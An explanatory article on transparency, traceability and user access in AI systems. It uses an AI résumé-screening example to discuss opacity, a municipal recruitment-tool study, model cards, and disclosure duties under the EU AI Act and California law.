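# Transparency, traceability and user access in AI systems

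## What an AI system consists of and why its users cannot look inside

Transparency, traceability and user access are three demands that laws, standards and customers place on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A system is transparent to a person to the extent that they can answer legitimate questions about it from the information available to them. It is traceable if connected records lead from an outcome back to the data, components, decisions and people that produced it. User access is what the people who use the system, or are affected by it, can actually see, obtain, test or contest. A system can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. For instance, an employer might publish a good description of its hiring software but keep no record of how the software scored applicants.

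Suppose someone applies for a job online and gets a rejection two days later. The employer rents a screening tool from a software company. For each application, the tool sends the candidate's text to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of writing to produce text in reply to text, and requests a score. The model runs on a third company's servers. The tool's maker has no copy of the model and reaches it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's and receive the answers. The recruiter sees the candidates ranked by score, invites the top twenty to interview and sends everyone else the same rejection letter.

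Arrangements of this kind are common, though there seems to be no firm count. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) repeats a figure that "allegedly" roughly 90% of employers use AI tools to filter and rank candidates. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) says earlier machine-learning tools often compared keywords in the résumé with those in the job description. Language models can process free text and write out reasons for a score, which is much of their appeal to employers.

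### The parties

The European Union's AI Act divides its duties for high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, between two main parties. These are the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. In the example, the employer is the deployer, and the company that supplies the model and the company that supplies the screening tool are both providers. The recruiter is the user. The applicant is an affected person, meaning someone the system helps to make a decision about, and may never use the system. An auditor and a regulator are outside the transaction. The auditor examines the system or its maker against stated criteria and reports the result, and the regulator is the public authority that enforces the law.

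The parties can dispute who made a decision. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's human-resources software, and the company is defending a lawsuit in California, *Mobley v. Workday*. The plaintiffs allege that its AI features screened out applicants at other companies. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported in June that Workday must face such claims. In filings of November 2026, Workday called itself a software vendor that made none of the contested decisions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that each customer switches on and configures the features itself. The court has not ruled on these arguments.

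More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case, and Workday contends that for the overwhelming majority there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday argues that this is a reason to break up the group, but it also means that applicants cannot tell from a rejection whether software took part. HR Dive reported that even the list of customers that had enabled the AI features was disclosed under a court order.

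### The layers of a deployed system

A model, such as GPT-5, is only one part of an AI system. ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, makes this distinction and describes how developers build such systems in stages. The screening tool has a similar structure, and different people can see different parts of it.

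The oldest layer of an AI system is its **training data**, a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet, which the model's developer gathers, cleans and filters. Almost nobody outside the developer's staff can see it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, found that companies are least transparent about data, as did its 2023 and 2024 editions.

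The **training code** turns the data into a model. It determines how the model changes after each mistake and, in later rounds of training, which outputs earn a reward. It also normally stays inside the company.

Training produces the model's **weights**, the numbers that set the strength of each connection between its small processing units. Only the developer of a closed model and those who host it for the developer have its weights, and customers send requests to the model through an API. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

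The **system prompt** consists of standing instructions in ordinary language, which apply across conversations and take priority over what a user types. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a stack in which the model's provider sets baseline rules, the application's developer adds instructions within those limits, and end users may state preferences at the lowest priority. In a screening tool, the developer's part might resemble *AutoScreen-FW*, which gives the model a persona, evaluation criteria and sample résumés. Most model providers keep their own system prompts confidential, and many instruct their models not to reveal them. A score can therefore reflect instructions from several parties, none of whom has seen all of them.

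**Retrieval and tools** bring in material from outside the model at the time of the request. The screening tool may fetch the job description or the employer's hiring policy and add it to the prompt; other systems search the web or run code. Retrieval can make an answer more current, but *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems, points out that it can also let in stale or poisoned evidence. The tool's maker can usually see what its software fetched, but the recruiter can see it only if the maker displays it.

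**Safety filters** are separate programs that inspect the model's inputs and outputs and block some of them. Their operators know the rules, but everyone else sees at most a refusal or a missing result.

**Routing** determines which model handles a request, and under what conditions. A model name may be an alias that the provider later points at a newer version. A service may pick a cheaper or stronger model depending on the prompt, or switch to another when the first is overloaded. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) surveyed the documentation of eight platforms and serving tools in April 2026. It found that many expose fragments of this information, such as the service tier or the model selected, but none supplies a portable record of the full route behind an answer. Typically, the user sees a response, the developer sees a model name, and the administrator sees a usage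 total. An AI system could therefore score two applicants under different conditions on the same afternoon without the recruiter knowing.

The **user interface** is the only layer that everyone sees, but different users see different parts of it. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, studied a commercial recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool conducts chat interviews and scores the answers. Candidates see a total score, and recruiters also see a score for each question. Neither group can see that human evaluators, rather than software, scored a minority of the candidates. The supplier's documentation describes the rule for sending answers to a human evaluator, but the recruiter's screen does not show which candidates it applied to.

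The system also includes **the organisation**, meaning the people who choose the criteria, set the cut-off and decide whether anyone reviews candidates below it. Brännström and colleagues modelled three ways of fitting the same tool into the municipality's hiring. In the lightest, the tool takes in applications and removes those that fail mandatory requirements, and people assess the rest. In the middle version, the tool's ranking replaces the separate scores that the recruiter and manager used to give before their selection meeting. In the fullest version, there is no meeting, and candidates below a threshold are rejected without a person seeing them. The software is identical in all three, so inspecting it alone could not establish whether a person or the tool rejected a given candidate. The human decisions were not much easier to examine, because before any AI was introduced, the municipality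 made no formal record of the grounds on which its selection meetings chose people.

### Three sources of opacity

In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people who receive an algorithm's decision rarely know how it was reached.

One reason users cannot look inside AI systems is **secrecy**. Companies and governments conceal how their systems work, sometimes to protect a competitive advantage and sometimes because disclosure would help people game the system. These motives can be legitimate. Neumann and colleagues list protecting proprietary information and preventing attacks that insert hostile instructions among the reasons for hiding system prompts.

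Another reason is **lack of technical skill**. Reading and writing code are specialist skills, so most applicants could not use a screening tool's source code even if they had it.

The last is **the scale and form of learned models**. Burrell argues that a model tuned mathematically over a very large number of variables does not work in steps that match human reasoning. Her example is a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might look for a closed loop or a horizontal bar, but the network does not divide the task into parts like these, and a picture of its weights does not show any such parts.

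By contrast, a traditional screening program might contain the line "if years_of_experience < 3: reject". A programmer who finds that line knows why an applicant with two years' experience was rejected, what would have changed the result, and that everyone else in that position was rejected too. Large programs run to millions of lines and can also be hard to understand, but each line still specifies an operation in terms that somebody chose.

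A neural network also consists of simple operations. Each unit takes in numbers *x₁, x₂, … xₙ*, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

output = *f*(*w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + … + *wₙxₙ* + *b*)

The output becomes an input to units in the next layer, and this repeats through many layers. In a language model, the first inputs are numbers that stand for pieces of text, and there are billions of weights. No programmer wrote "three years" anywhere. If the network gives lower scores for short experience, that tendency is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes. Someone with the weights, the prompt and the right settings could recompute the applicant's score and still not know whether a gap in her employment counted against her.

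A system that learns from data can still be easy to understand. If a developer uses past data to fit the formula "score = 5 × years of experience + 10 if the applicant has a degree", the 5 and the 10 are learned weights, and anyone can read the rule from them. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, count linear models, and models with few features and interactions, among the easiest to interpret. Models become harder to interpret when they have many weights whose effects depend on one another. Researchers can recover some of what a large network's internals represent, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

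Publication therefore removes secrecy but not the other barriers to understanding. If both companies in the example put all their data, code, weights and prompts online, the applicant still could not use most of it. She could pay an expert to make up for her lack of skill, but the expert would then face billions of numbers and no stated rule. Williams and colleagues quote a similar judgement that disclosing ordinary source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

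Reading the system prompt takes no technical skill. The applicant might find in it the sentence "Do not penalise career breaks". She would then know what the tool's maker intended, but not whether the model's scores follow the instruction. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory claims about how reliably they work. Publishing the prompt is still useful, since an instruction to penalise career breaks would be strong evidence against the tool.

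A later philosophical paper, *On the opacity of deep neural networks*, divides Burrell's problem further into inference-opacity, which concerns how a trained network gets from an input to an output, and training-opacity, which concerns how training produced that network. The applicant could ask why this model gave her a low score, or why a model trained in this way came to score people like her low. Answering one question may not answer the other.

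### What each party wants to know

After more than ten hours of interviews with the municipality and the tool's supplier, Brännström and colleagues drew up lists of questions for the people involved in the municipality's hiring. The applicant's, recruiter's and employer's questions below largely follow theirs, adapted to a tool that runs on another company's model.

| Party | Questions | Where the answers lie |
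|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Did software score me? At what step did I drop out, and against which criteria? What would have changed the result? | The employer knows the step and the criteria. Testing a changed application requires access to the tool. |
| Recruiter | Does this candidate meet the criteria? What supports the score? Did all candidates get consistent treatment? | Partly in the application itself, partly in scoring details that the tool's maker may not display. |
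| Employer | Can we justify this choice over the others? Can we take responsibility for it, given how we reached it? | In the employer's own records, if it kept any, and with the tool's maker. |
| Tool's maker | Which version of the model produced the score? Do our instructions have the effect we intended? | The model's provider knows the version. Only testing can establish the effect. |
| Regulator | Did the process disadvantage a protected group? Did people follow the official procedure? Who is responsible? | Across all three organisations. |

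Some questions about an AI system may not be answerable from any of its records. Workday notes in its filings that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that the plaintiffs obtained from the company contain no ages. Even full access to such records would not settle whether the software disadvantaged older applicants, because someone would first have to find out the applicants' ages.

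The questions also call for different kinds of answer, which people often confuse. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model's internal computation produces its outputs. An explanation is an account, given to someone, of why a system produced a particular output, and it may not match the actual computation. Accountability is an identifiable party's duty to answer for a system's behaviour and bear the consequences. If the screening tool attaches a paragraph of reasons to each score, the recruiter has an explanation, but it may be that nobody can interpret the model well enough to check it. The employer can be accountable for the rejection whether or not anyone can check the explanation.

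Williams and colleagues consider accountability necessary for the other concepts to be effective, because a duty to be transparent achieves little if nobody has to answer for breaching it. They break accountability down into practical questions: who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, for what purpose and through what mechanism. The parties in *Mobley v. Workday* are still disputing who is accountable.

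## Transparency as the ability to answer questions about a system

People often talk about transparency as a property of a system, and so do technical standards. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) calls it "the property of a system that stakeholders receive relevant information about the system". *IEEE P7001*, a paper on the draft of an engineering standard for autonomous systems, treats transparency as a measurable property that systems can have to different degrees.

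The same system can be transparent to one person and opaque to another. The engineer who maintains the screening tool may be able to look up the model version, the instructions and the raw score behind a rejection, while the applicant has only a letter. Both are dealing with the same software, so the software alone cannot explain the difference in what they can find out. The ISO/IEC wording partly reflects this, because whether stakeholders receive relevant information depends on who they are and what they want to know. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that debates about AI use "transparency" and "opacity" both for properties of systems and for the situation of the people trying to understand them.

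It is more useful to treat transparency as a relation between a system and a particular party, the degree to which that party can answer its legitimate questions about the system. The system's design still limits which questions anyone can answer. If the tool never stores its scores, neither the applicant nor the engineer can find out what the applicant's score was.

### What there is to know about a program

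Even an engineer with full access to a program can understand some things about it but not others. The philosopher Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three forms of transparency. The paper covers only opacity that skilled people face, and leaves aside secrecy and lay users.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, which takes more than the ability to read the code. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

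Creel holds that each form can exist without the others. Her example of functional transparency alone is LIME, a method that probes a model from outside and fits a simple formula to its behaviour around one case. A doctor using LIME on a diagnostic system might learn that a diagnosis of flu rested on sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue, but would learn nothing about the model's parts or how they operated on that run. Creel concedes that the diagnostic system never built such a formula itself, so this is functional transparency in a rather loose sense.

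For run transparency, she uses the example of Google's DeepDream, a technique for generating pictures of what an image classifier has learned to detect. The pictures for "dumbbell" often included forearms and biceps, which suggested that the training photographs usually showed somebody lifting the weight. The researchers learned something about the data, but could not easily tell which part of the network to change. A simpler example would be a log of the applicant's screening that records the exact text submitted, the model version and the score. Someone with the log would know what happened in that screening without knowing the scoring rule or how the code implements it.

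Structural transparency is the hardest form to find without the other two. Creel's closest example is a small neural network in which a patient person could trace the response of every unit and still be unable to say why the network classifies images correctly. But her definition of structural transparency requires understanding how the code brings about the algorithm, which seems impossible without knowing what the algorithm is. Her claim that the three forms are independent therefore looks weaker for structural transparency than for the other two.

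The distinction is useful because one form of transparency can reveal a fault that another does not. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same model in two standard software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors that other cosmologists had missed, although everybody knew what the programs were meant to calculate. Creel also discusses the risk scores that American courts use in bail and sentencing, which often draw on a defendant's prior arrests. If police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the bias is in the data, and inspecting the algorithm or the code will not reveal it. Likewise, publishing the scoring rule would not help the applicant if the screening tool had garbled her file when she uploaded it.

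### Roles, questions and networks

Brännström and colleagues start from what each person needs to know, rather than from what there is to know about a program, as Creel does. They describe a role by three things: the questions people in it legitimately need answered, what those people know about how the process is built, and what they can read from actual cases. They compare the last two to a manual and a wall of gauges. People need the manual to interpret the gauges, but it doesn't contain the current readings.

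A question is legitimate if it arises from the rights, obligations or practical responsibilities of the asker's role. A candidate who may contest an unfair decision needs to know the criteria, and a hiring manager who must justify a choice needs to know the reasons for it. The framework does not specify which questions qualify. Someone has to work that out from law, policy and professional duty, and the researchers report that many organisations struggle to do so. This is a weak point because an employer can easily count as transparent by drawing up a short list of questions.

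The next step is to draw the decision process as a network. Its "sites" hold information, such as an application, a score or a shortlist, and its "channels" are the steps that turn one piece of information into another. Anyone who knows more detail can split a channel into smaller ones. For example, "candidates go in and scored candidates come out" becomes "the software filters candidates, interviews them and then scores their answers".

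Finally, the researchers borrow from inquisitive semantics, a branch of logic that treats a question as a set of possible answers. In simplified form, let *A₁, A₂, … Aₖ* be the possible answers, each represented by the set of all networks in which it is true. Let *K* be the set of networks compatible with what a party knows. Then the party can answer the question if

*K* ⊆ *Aᵢ* for exactly one *i*

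A party can answer a question about a system when every possibility consistent with what the party knows gives the same answer. If the party's knowledge rules out some answers but leaves several open, the question is partly answerable. A question can also be unanswerable because it assumes something false.

The municipality's prospective recruitment tool, which interviews candidates by chat, gives an example of each. The researchers' network contains no path from the CV to the score, so the tool does not use the CV in scoring, and a candidate who asked how it had marked her CV would be assuming something false. Whether the scoring is automatic has no single answer, because the network contains three automated routes to a score and one human route, and does not determine which one a given candidate's answers took. How the tool scores free text cannot be answered at this level of detail, because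 the network shows that scoring as a single step with nothing inside it.

Answering many questions requires joining the networks of two organisations. The supplier's documents describe how the tool ranks candidates, and the municipality's describe what happens to the ranking. Whether the municipality's own staff had any part in a rejection depends on the combined path. The path also affects what a score means, because the tool's software scores each answer independently, while its human evaluators let earlier answers influence how they judge later ones. Two candidates with the same total may therefore have been assessed quite differently.

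The framework also limits what a role may infer from partial access. If the applicant can see six of her answers and her final score, but an undisclosed step might also have influenced the score, she cannot conclude that the six answers produced it. The framework allows such a conclusion only if the party can see every route between the two points it connects.

Under the paper's formal definition, a system is transparent to a role only if that role's access is enough to answer every question associated with the role. Few real processes would meet this standard, which is a reason to describe transparency in degrees, as the paper does elsewhere. But counting the answered questions would be misleading. An applicant might learn the criteria and the date of the decision but not whether anybody read her application, and her appeal could depend on that.

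### What the municipality could not answer

Brännström and colleagues applied this analysis to 24 questions from five roles. They judged each question for the municipality's existing process and for the three ways of adding the tool. The table shows some of the questions and leaves out the lightest way of adding the tool.

| Role and question | Existing process | Tool's ranking goes to a selection meeting | Automatic cut-off, for candidates below it |
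|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter: does this candidate meet the criteria? | Answerable | Partly | Blocked |
| Recruiter: can I verify consistent, non-discriminatory treatment? | Answerable | Answerable from the design, partly from actual cases | Blocked |
| HR manager: which steps touch personal data, and can I trace it? | Answerable | Blocked | Blocked |
| Appeals assessor: what was the decision based on? | Answerable with another role's help | Partly | Partly |
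| Appeals assessor: do the logs show that staff followed the procedure? | Blocked | Partly | Partly |

Two faults account for many of the gaps: undisclosed human scoring, which the supplier had outsourced, and the lack of formal records from the municipality's selection meetings. The human scoring was the only reason the HR manager could not trace personal data, and it left recruiters unsure what kind of judgement a score represented. The researchers considered the lack of tools for working with the supplier's system almost as harmful. Users could not search candidates' answers properly or rerun an assessment with one answer changed, so in practice they could not tell a candidate what would have altered her result.

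The last row of the table is an exception to the general pattern, because the tool made it easier to check whether staff had followed the procedure. This is presumably because the tool stored a score for every question, while the meetings had left only personal notes. Adding software to a poorly documented human process can therefore improve the record of a decision while making the reasons for it harder to discover.

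The researchers also imagine an appeal. A candidate gives hostile replies to the third and fourth questions and scores zero on both, then answers the next sixteen very competently but gets low marks for all of them. The assessor knows that the software scores each answer independently, so the later marks look wrong. They would make more sense if a human evaluator had been put off by the earlier replies, but the assessor cannot see whether a human was involved. The supplier's system contains that information but does not pass it on to the assessor.

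After the assessment, the municipality began logging informal decisions, and the supplier had to disclose which candidates its evaluators had scored. These changes were small relative to the number of questions they affected. The evidence is limited because the municipality had not yet adopted the tool, so everything in the table beyond the existing process is a prediction from a model. The verdicts are also the researchers' own, and Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that was paid to carry out the assessment, although it was not paid for the academic work.

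### Whether the answer must be understood

Brännström and colleagues deliberately leave the recipient's ability to understand an answer out of their account of transparency. They argue that good teaching cannot help if the system does not contain the answer, and that a clear but false explanation of the process does nothing for fairness or the right to contest a decision. They add that people can usually follow the answers to questions that arise from their own job or rights.

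The first argument shows that answerability comes before comprehension, but not that transparency is possible without comprehension. Suppose the employer sent the applicant a complete technical log of her screening that contained the answer to every question on her list. By the formal definition, the system would be transparent to her even if she could not read any of the log. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a similar case, in which an economist uses a public server to post spreadsheets that only other economists can decipher. He says the information is available only in a minimal sense, because the purpose of transparency is to let people make decisions.

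An applicant has an answer only when she, or someone she can realistically turn to for help, can extract it from the information, so comprehension belongs in the definition of transparency. Unreadable records are still a separate problem from missing or inaccessible ones because the remedies differ. Someone has to create a missing record or open access to an existing one, whereas an unreadable record requires a translator or an expert.

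### Two standards

The international standards are meant to accommodate different audiences without listing questions for each case. ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025, is essentially a vocabulary that defines items of information about AI systems and relates them to the objectives of different stakeholders. For example, a customer might want to know whether a system suits their situation, while an auditor checks whether it meets requirements.

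The final draft groups the items by whether they describe the system's social and environmental context, the system as a whole, the model or the datasets. The entries for a dataset include its provenance, preparation and biases. Those for a system include its performance and the access it gives to its internal elements. None of these levels covers individual decisions, so the tool's maker could fill in every heading without telling the applicant what happened to her application.

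According to *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, published by the engineering association IEEE, its standard IEEE 7001-2021 sets five levels of transparency for each category of stakeholder, from minimally acceptable to stringent, and designers can assess them objectively. The draft described in *IEEE P7001* covers five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A buyer could therefore demand a higher level of transparency for investigators than for bystanders.

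This standard does take account of comprehension. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* summarises its definition of transparency as conveying relevant information about the causes of a system's behaviour in a comprehensible form. The paper describes an experiment whose designers followed the standard. They gave participants more and better information, and supported it with gestures by the robot and signs in the room.

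Buyers can compare products using graded levels, but not using a set of questions for one municipality. However, a product can reach a high level and still leave a particular question unanswered. The rejected applicant also fits awkwardly into the five groups. She does not use the tool, and "bystander" does not describe her well because she is the person being scored.

### Seeing without understanding or power

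*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) challenges the assumption that people who can see inside a system can understand and govern it. It lists ten limitations of transparency, several of which concern understanding. When Google's Photos app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with complete access to the system could not say exactly where the fault was. An organisation can also comply with a demand for records by printing hundreds of reams of paper, so that nobody finds the page that matters. And an algorithm may have changed since it was published.

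Ananny and Crawford's other main complaint is that transparency may have no effect on power. It can work through shame only if the people exposed are vulnerable to shame, and they note that data brokers have so far withstood calls for openness. Transparency also burdens individuals with finding the information, interpreting it and deciding what to do about it. They recommend looking across a system, at how its people, institutions and software interact, instead of inside one component.

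Defining transparency as the ability to answer questions addresses much of the complaint about understanding, because an organisation that produces many documents is not transparent if readers cannot get answers from them. The recruitment study also looked across two organisations, and it found the most damaging faults outside any model, in an undisclosed procedure and an unrecorded meeting.

The complaint about power is harder to answer. If the applicant learns that an automatic cut-off eliminated her, she still needs a right of appeal and somebody obliged to hear it. Brännström and colleagues acknowledge that a person may have all the relevant information but no authority to act on it. Pamuk goes further in *Beyond Transparency*, arguing that transparency about government algorithms and explanations of what would have changed a decision both promise to empower people but create problematic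 dependence. These are good reasons to deny that transparency is enough for accountability, but they do not show that it is dispensable, because an applicant who does not know that software rejected her has little basis for an appeal.

Others have treated the limitations of transparency as a guide to better practice. *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* (2023) builds on Ananny and Crawford's suggestion that these limitations are "openings", and proposes explaining public-sector systems in ways that are relevant and useful to different publics.

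### The cost of having to justify oneself

Nguyen raises a different worry, that transparency can damage the work it exposes. He develops a remark from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 Reith Lectures that people who know their words will become public may "massage the truth". His main argument is that public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts, who cannot follow many of the experts' real reasons. Some of the reasoning is technical, and some depends on trained perception, as when a paediatrician sees at a glance that a baby is ill. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer reasons that outsiders can follow, and this distorts what they say and do.

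The distortion comes in degrees. Experts may invent acceptable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds, confine themselves to actions they can defend in public or, at worst, adopt the public criterion as their own goal. Nguyen's evidence comes mostly from simple metrics. Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, long relied on how little they spent on overheads, and charities responded by cutting staff they needed. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by arrests and convictions, so a country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty could appear to be failing.

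Something similar could happen in hiring. A recruiter who must defend every rejection to the candidate has a reason to prefer criteria that are easy to state and check, such as years of experience, over their own judgement of who would be good at the job. The municipality's new logging rules might have this effect on its selection meetings, although Brännström and colleagues do not report on it. The argument applies less directly to the software, which has no professional judgement to protect from scrutiny. It does apply to the people who choose the software's criteria, who may prefer those that are simplest to explain.

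Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes bias and corruption, and thinks close surveillance is sometimes justified where power is great and corruption likely. His argument against transparency is strongest when information is disclosed to the general public, and he regards disclosure to fellow experts as less intrusive. A role-based account can use this difference. The applicant could learn the criteria applied to her and her result, while an appeals assessor with the relevant training could examine the recruiter's full reasons.

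That arrangement asks the applicant to trust the assessor. In Nguyen's example, a university has one philosophy department check another's work, which may satisfy people who trust philosophers but not a state legislator who suspects the whole subject is worthless. Similarly, a second recruiter's opinion will not reassure an applicant who thinks recruiters in general are biased.

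## What developers must disclose and what they do disclose

An appeals assessor can examine the reasons for a rejection only if someone has passed on the relevant information. The employer and the screening tool's maker depend partly on their own suppliers to disclose it. Developers customarily use several kinds of document for this purpose, and the law now requires some of them.

### The standard documents

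A datasheet should explain why a dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what the dataset is suitable for and who maintains it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, borrowing the idea from the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. If the tool's maker tested its product on old résumés, a datasheet would show whether most of them came from one country or one profession.

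In 2019, researchers at Google proposed the model card, a document that describes a trained model. Their template covers the model's intended and unsuitable uses, its training and evaluation data, its test results (broken down by demographic group where relevant) and ethical considerations. The format spread after Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, adopted it.

A system card describes a product, including the filters and usage rules around the model. It has no agreed template, and AI companies mostly use the name for the safety reports they publish with new models. The contents vary even within one company. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 explained how human reviewers and automated classifiers enforced its usage policies, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found much less about enforcement in the card for a later model, o3.

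Like a product manual, instructions for use tell a deployer how to operate a system, how to interpret its output and when not to rely on it.

### What model cards leave out

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared real model cards with the expectations set out in the AI ethics literature. The study analysed 26 ethics guidelines, three documentation templates, three earlier studies of model cards and ten model cards, and identified 43 documentation requirements. Five of the ten cards were chosen at random from those the earlier studies had praised, and the other five came from the 30 models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

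All ten cards gave some information on the quality of the model's training or evaluation, and nearly all stated its intended uses. None explained how to interpret the model's predictions, how a person could override them, or what trade-offs the developers had made between goals such as accuracy and fairness. None recorded where, how and when the developers had obtained the training data. Only one reported on an audit. Many cards warned of possible bias but gave almost no detail on how the developers had looked for it, which the maker of a screening tool would probably most want to know.

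Together, the five praised cards covered only 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five trending cards covered 11. This is partly because the original model card template includes only 20 of the 43. But developers also leave out information that the template includes, and Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that some may see the card mainly as a way to advertise the model's capabilities.

Ten cards are a small sample, and one researcher did most of the final analysis. All the cards link to other documents, which may contain some of the missing information. A few of the requirements also fit a finished product better than a bare model. For example, whoever builds a chat interface decides how to tell people they are talking to an AI.

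### Duties under the EU's AI Act

Model cards are voluntary, but the AI Act makes several kinds of disclosure compulsory. Each has a particular recipient.

| Recipient | What the provider must supply | Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities, and the bodies that certify products | Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Article 11 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Deployers | Instructions for using a high-risk system | Article 13 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
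| People who interact directly with an AI system | Notice that it is an AI | Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 |
| Authorities, on request | Technical documentation of a general-purpose model | Article 53 | 2 August 2025 |
| Companies that build on the model | Information about its capabilities and limitations | Article 53 | 2 August 2025 |
| The public | A summary of the content used to train the model | Article 53 | 2 August 2025 |

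The technical documentation under Article 11 must show that a high-risk system complies with the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, allows small and medium-sized companies to supply this documentation on a simplified form. Article 11 does not give the applicant a right to see the documentation.

The instructions for deployers must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, they must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger people's rights, and the arrangements for human oversight. They must also describe any mechanisms for collecting and reading the system's logs. However, a provider has to report how the system performs for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", and to describe its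 ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". The provider of a recruitment tool would struggle to argue that reporting performance by age or sex is inappropriate, but the wording lets the provider decide first.

Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with one, unless it is obvious. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that people must be told no later than the first interaction. A candidate interviewed by a chatbot would therefore get a notice, but the applicant in the example would not, because she only fills in a form and never interacts with the model that scores her. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but it is one of the high-risk rules, which do not yet apply.

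Companies like the one that hosts the model in the example bear the duties for general-purpose models, which include large language models. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires these companies to give anyone integrating the model into a system enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act, though they may protect their trade secrets. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for such models. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the law classes them as posing systemic risk, but they still need a public summary.

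The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a tool's maker that fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on its own data, takes on all these duties only in exceptional cases. But the maker is still the provider of the screening tool and needs facts about the model to document the tool. The Act therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider will get. The July amendments introduced fines for breaching this requirement.

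### The delay and the exemption for older systems

The amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules for recruitment tools, and for the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons are the late arrival of technical standards and the slow establishment of national authorities. The amendments did not delay the notice under Article 50(1) or, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) points out, the duties for general-purpose models.

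A less conspicuous exemption for existing systems may matter more than the delay. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one copy of a screening tool before December 2027 can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A private employer could in principle use an undocumented tool beyond that date. In practice, makers of language-model products change them often, so how long the exemption lasts may depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change.

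### California and other American rules

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model of this kind, they must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks, including any role outside evaluators played. They may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security.

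The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Unfair rejection of job applicants falls well outside this definition, so the law would do little for the applicant even if the screening tool used a covered model. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. That month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

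### What companies disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the main attempt to measure what developers of large models make public. Its latest edition, published in December 2025, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects.

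The team contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, and the team compiled reports on six others from public sources with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored each of these 13 companies on every indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

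The mean score on the Index was 40.69. IBM scored 95, its highest score ever and the highest any company has received, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The top three all sell mainly to businesses, and the researchers suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it.

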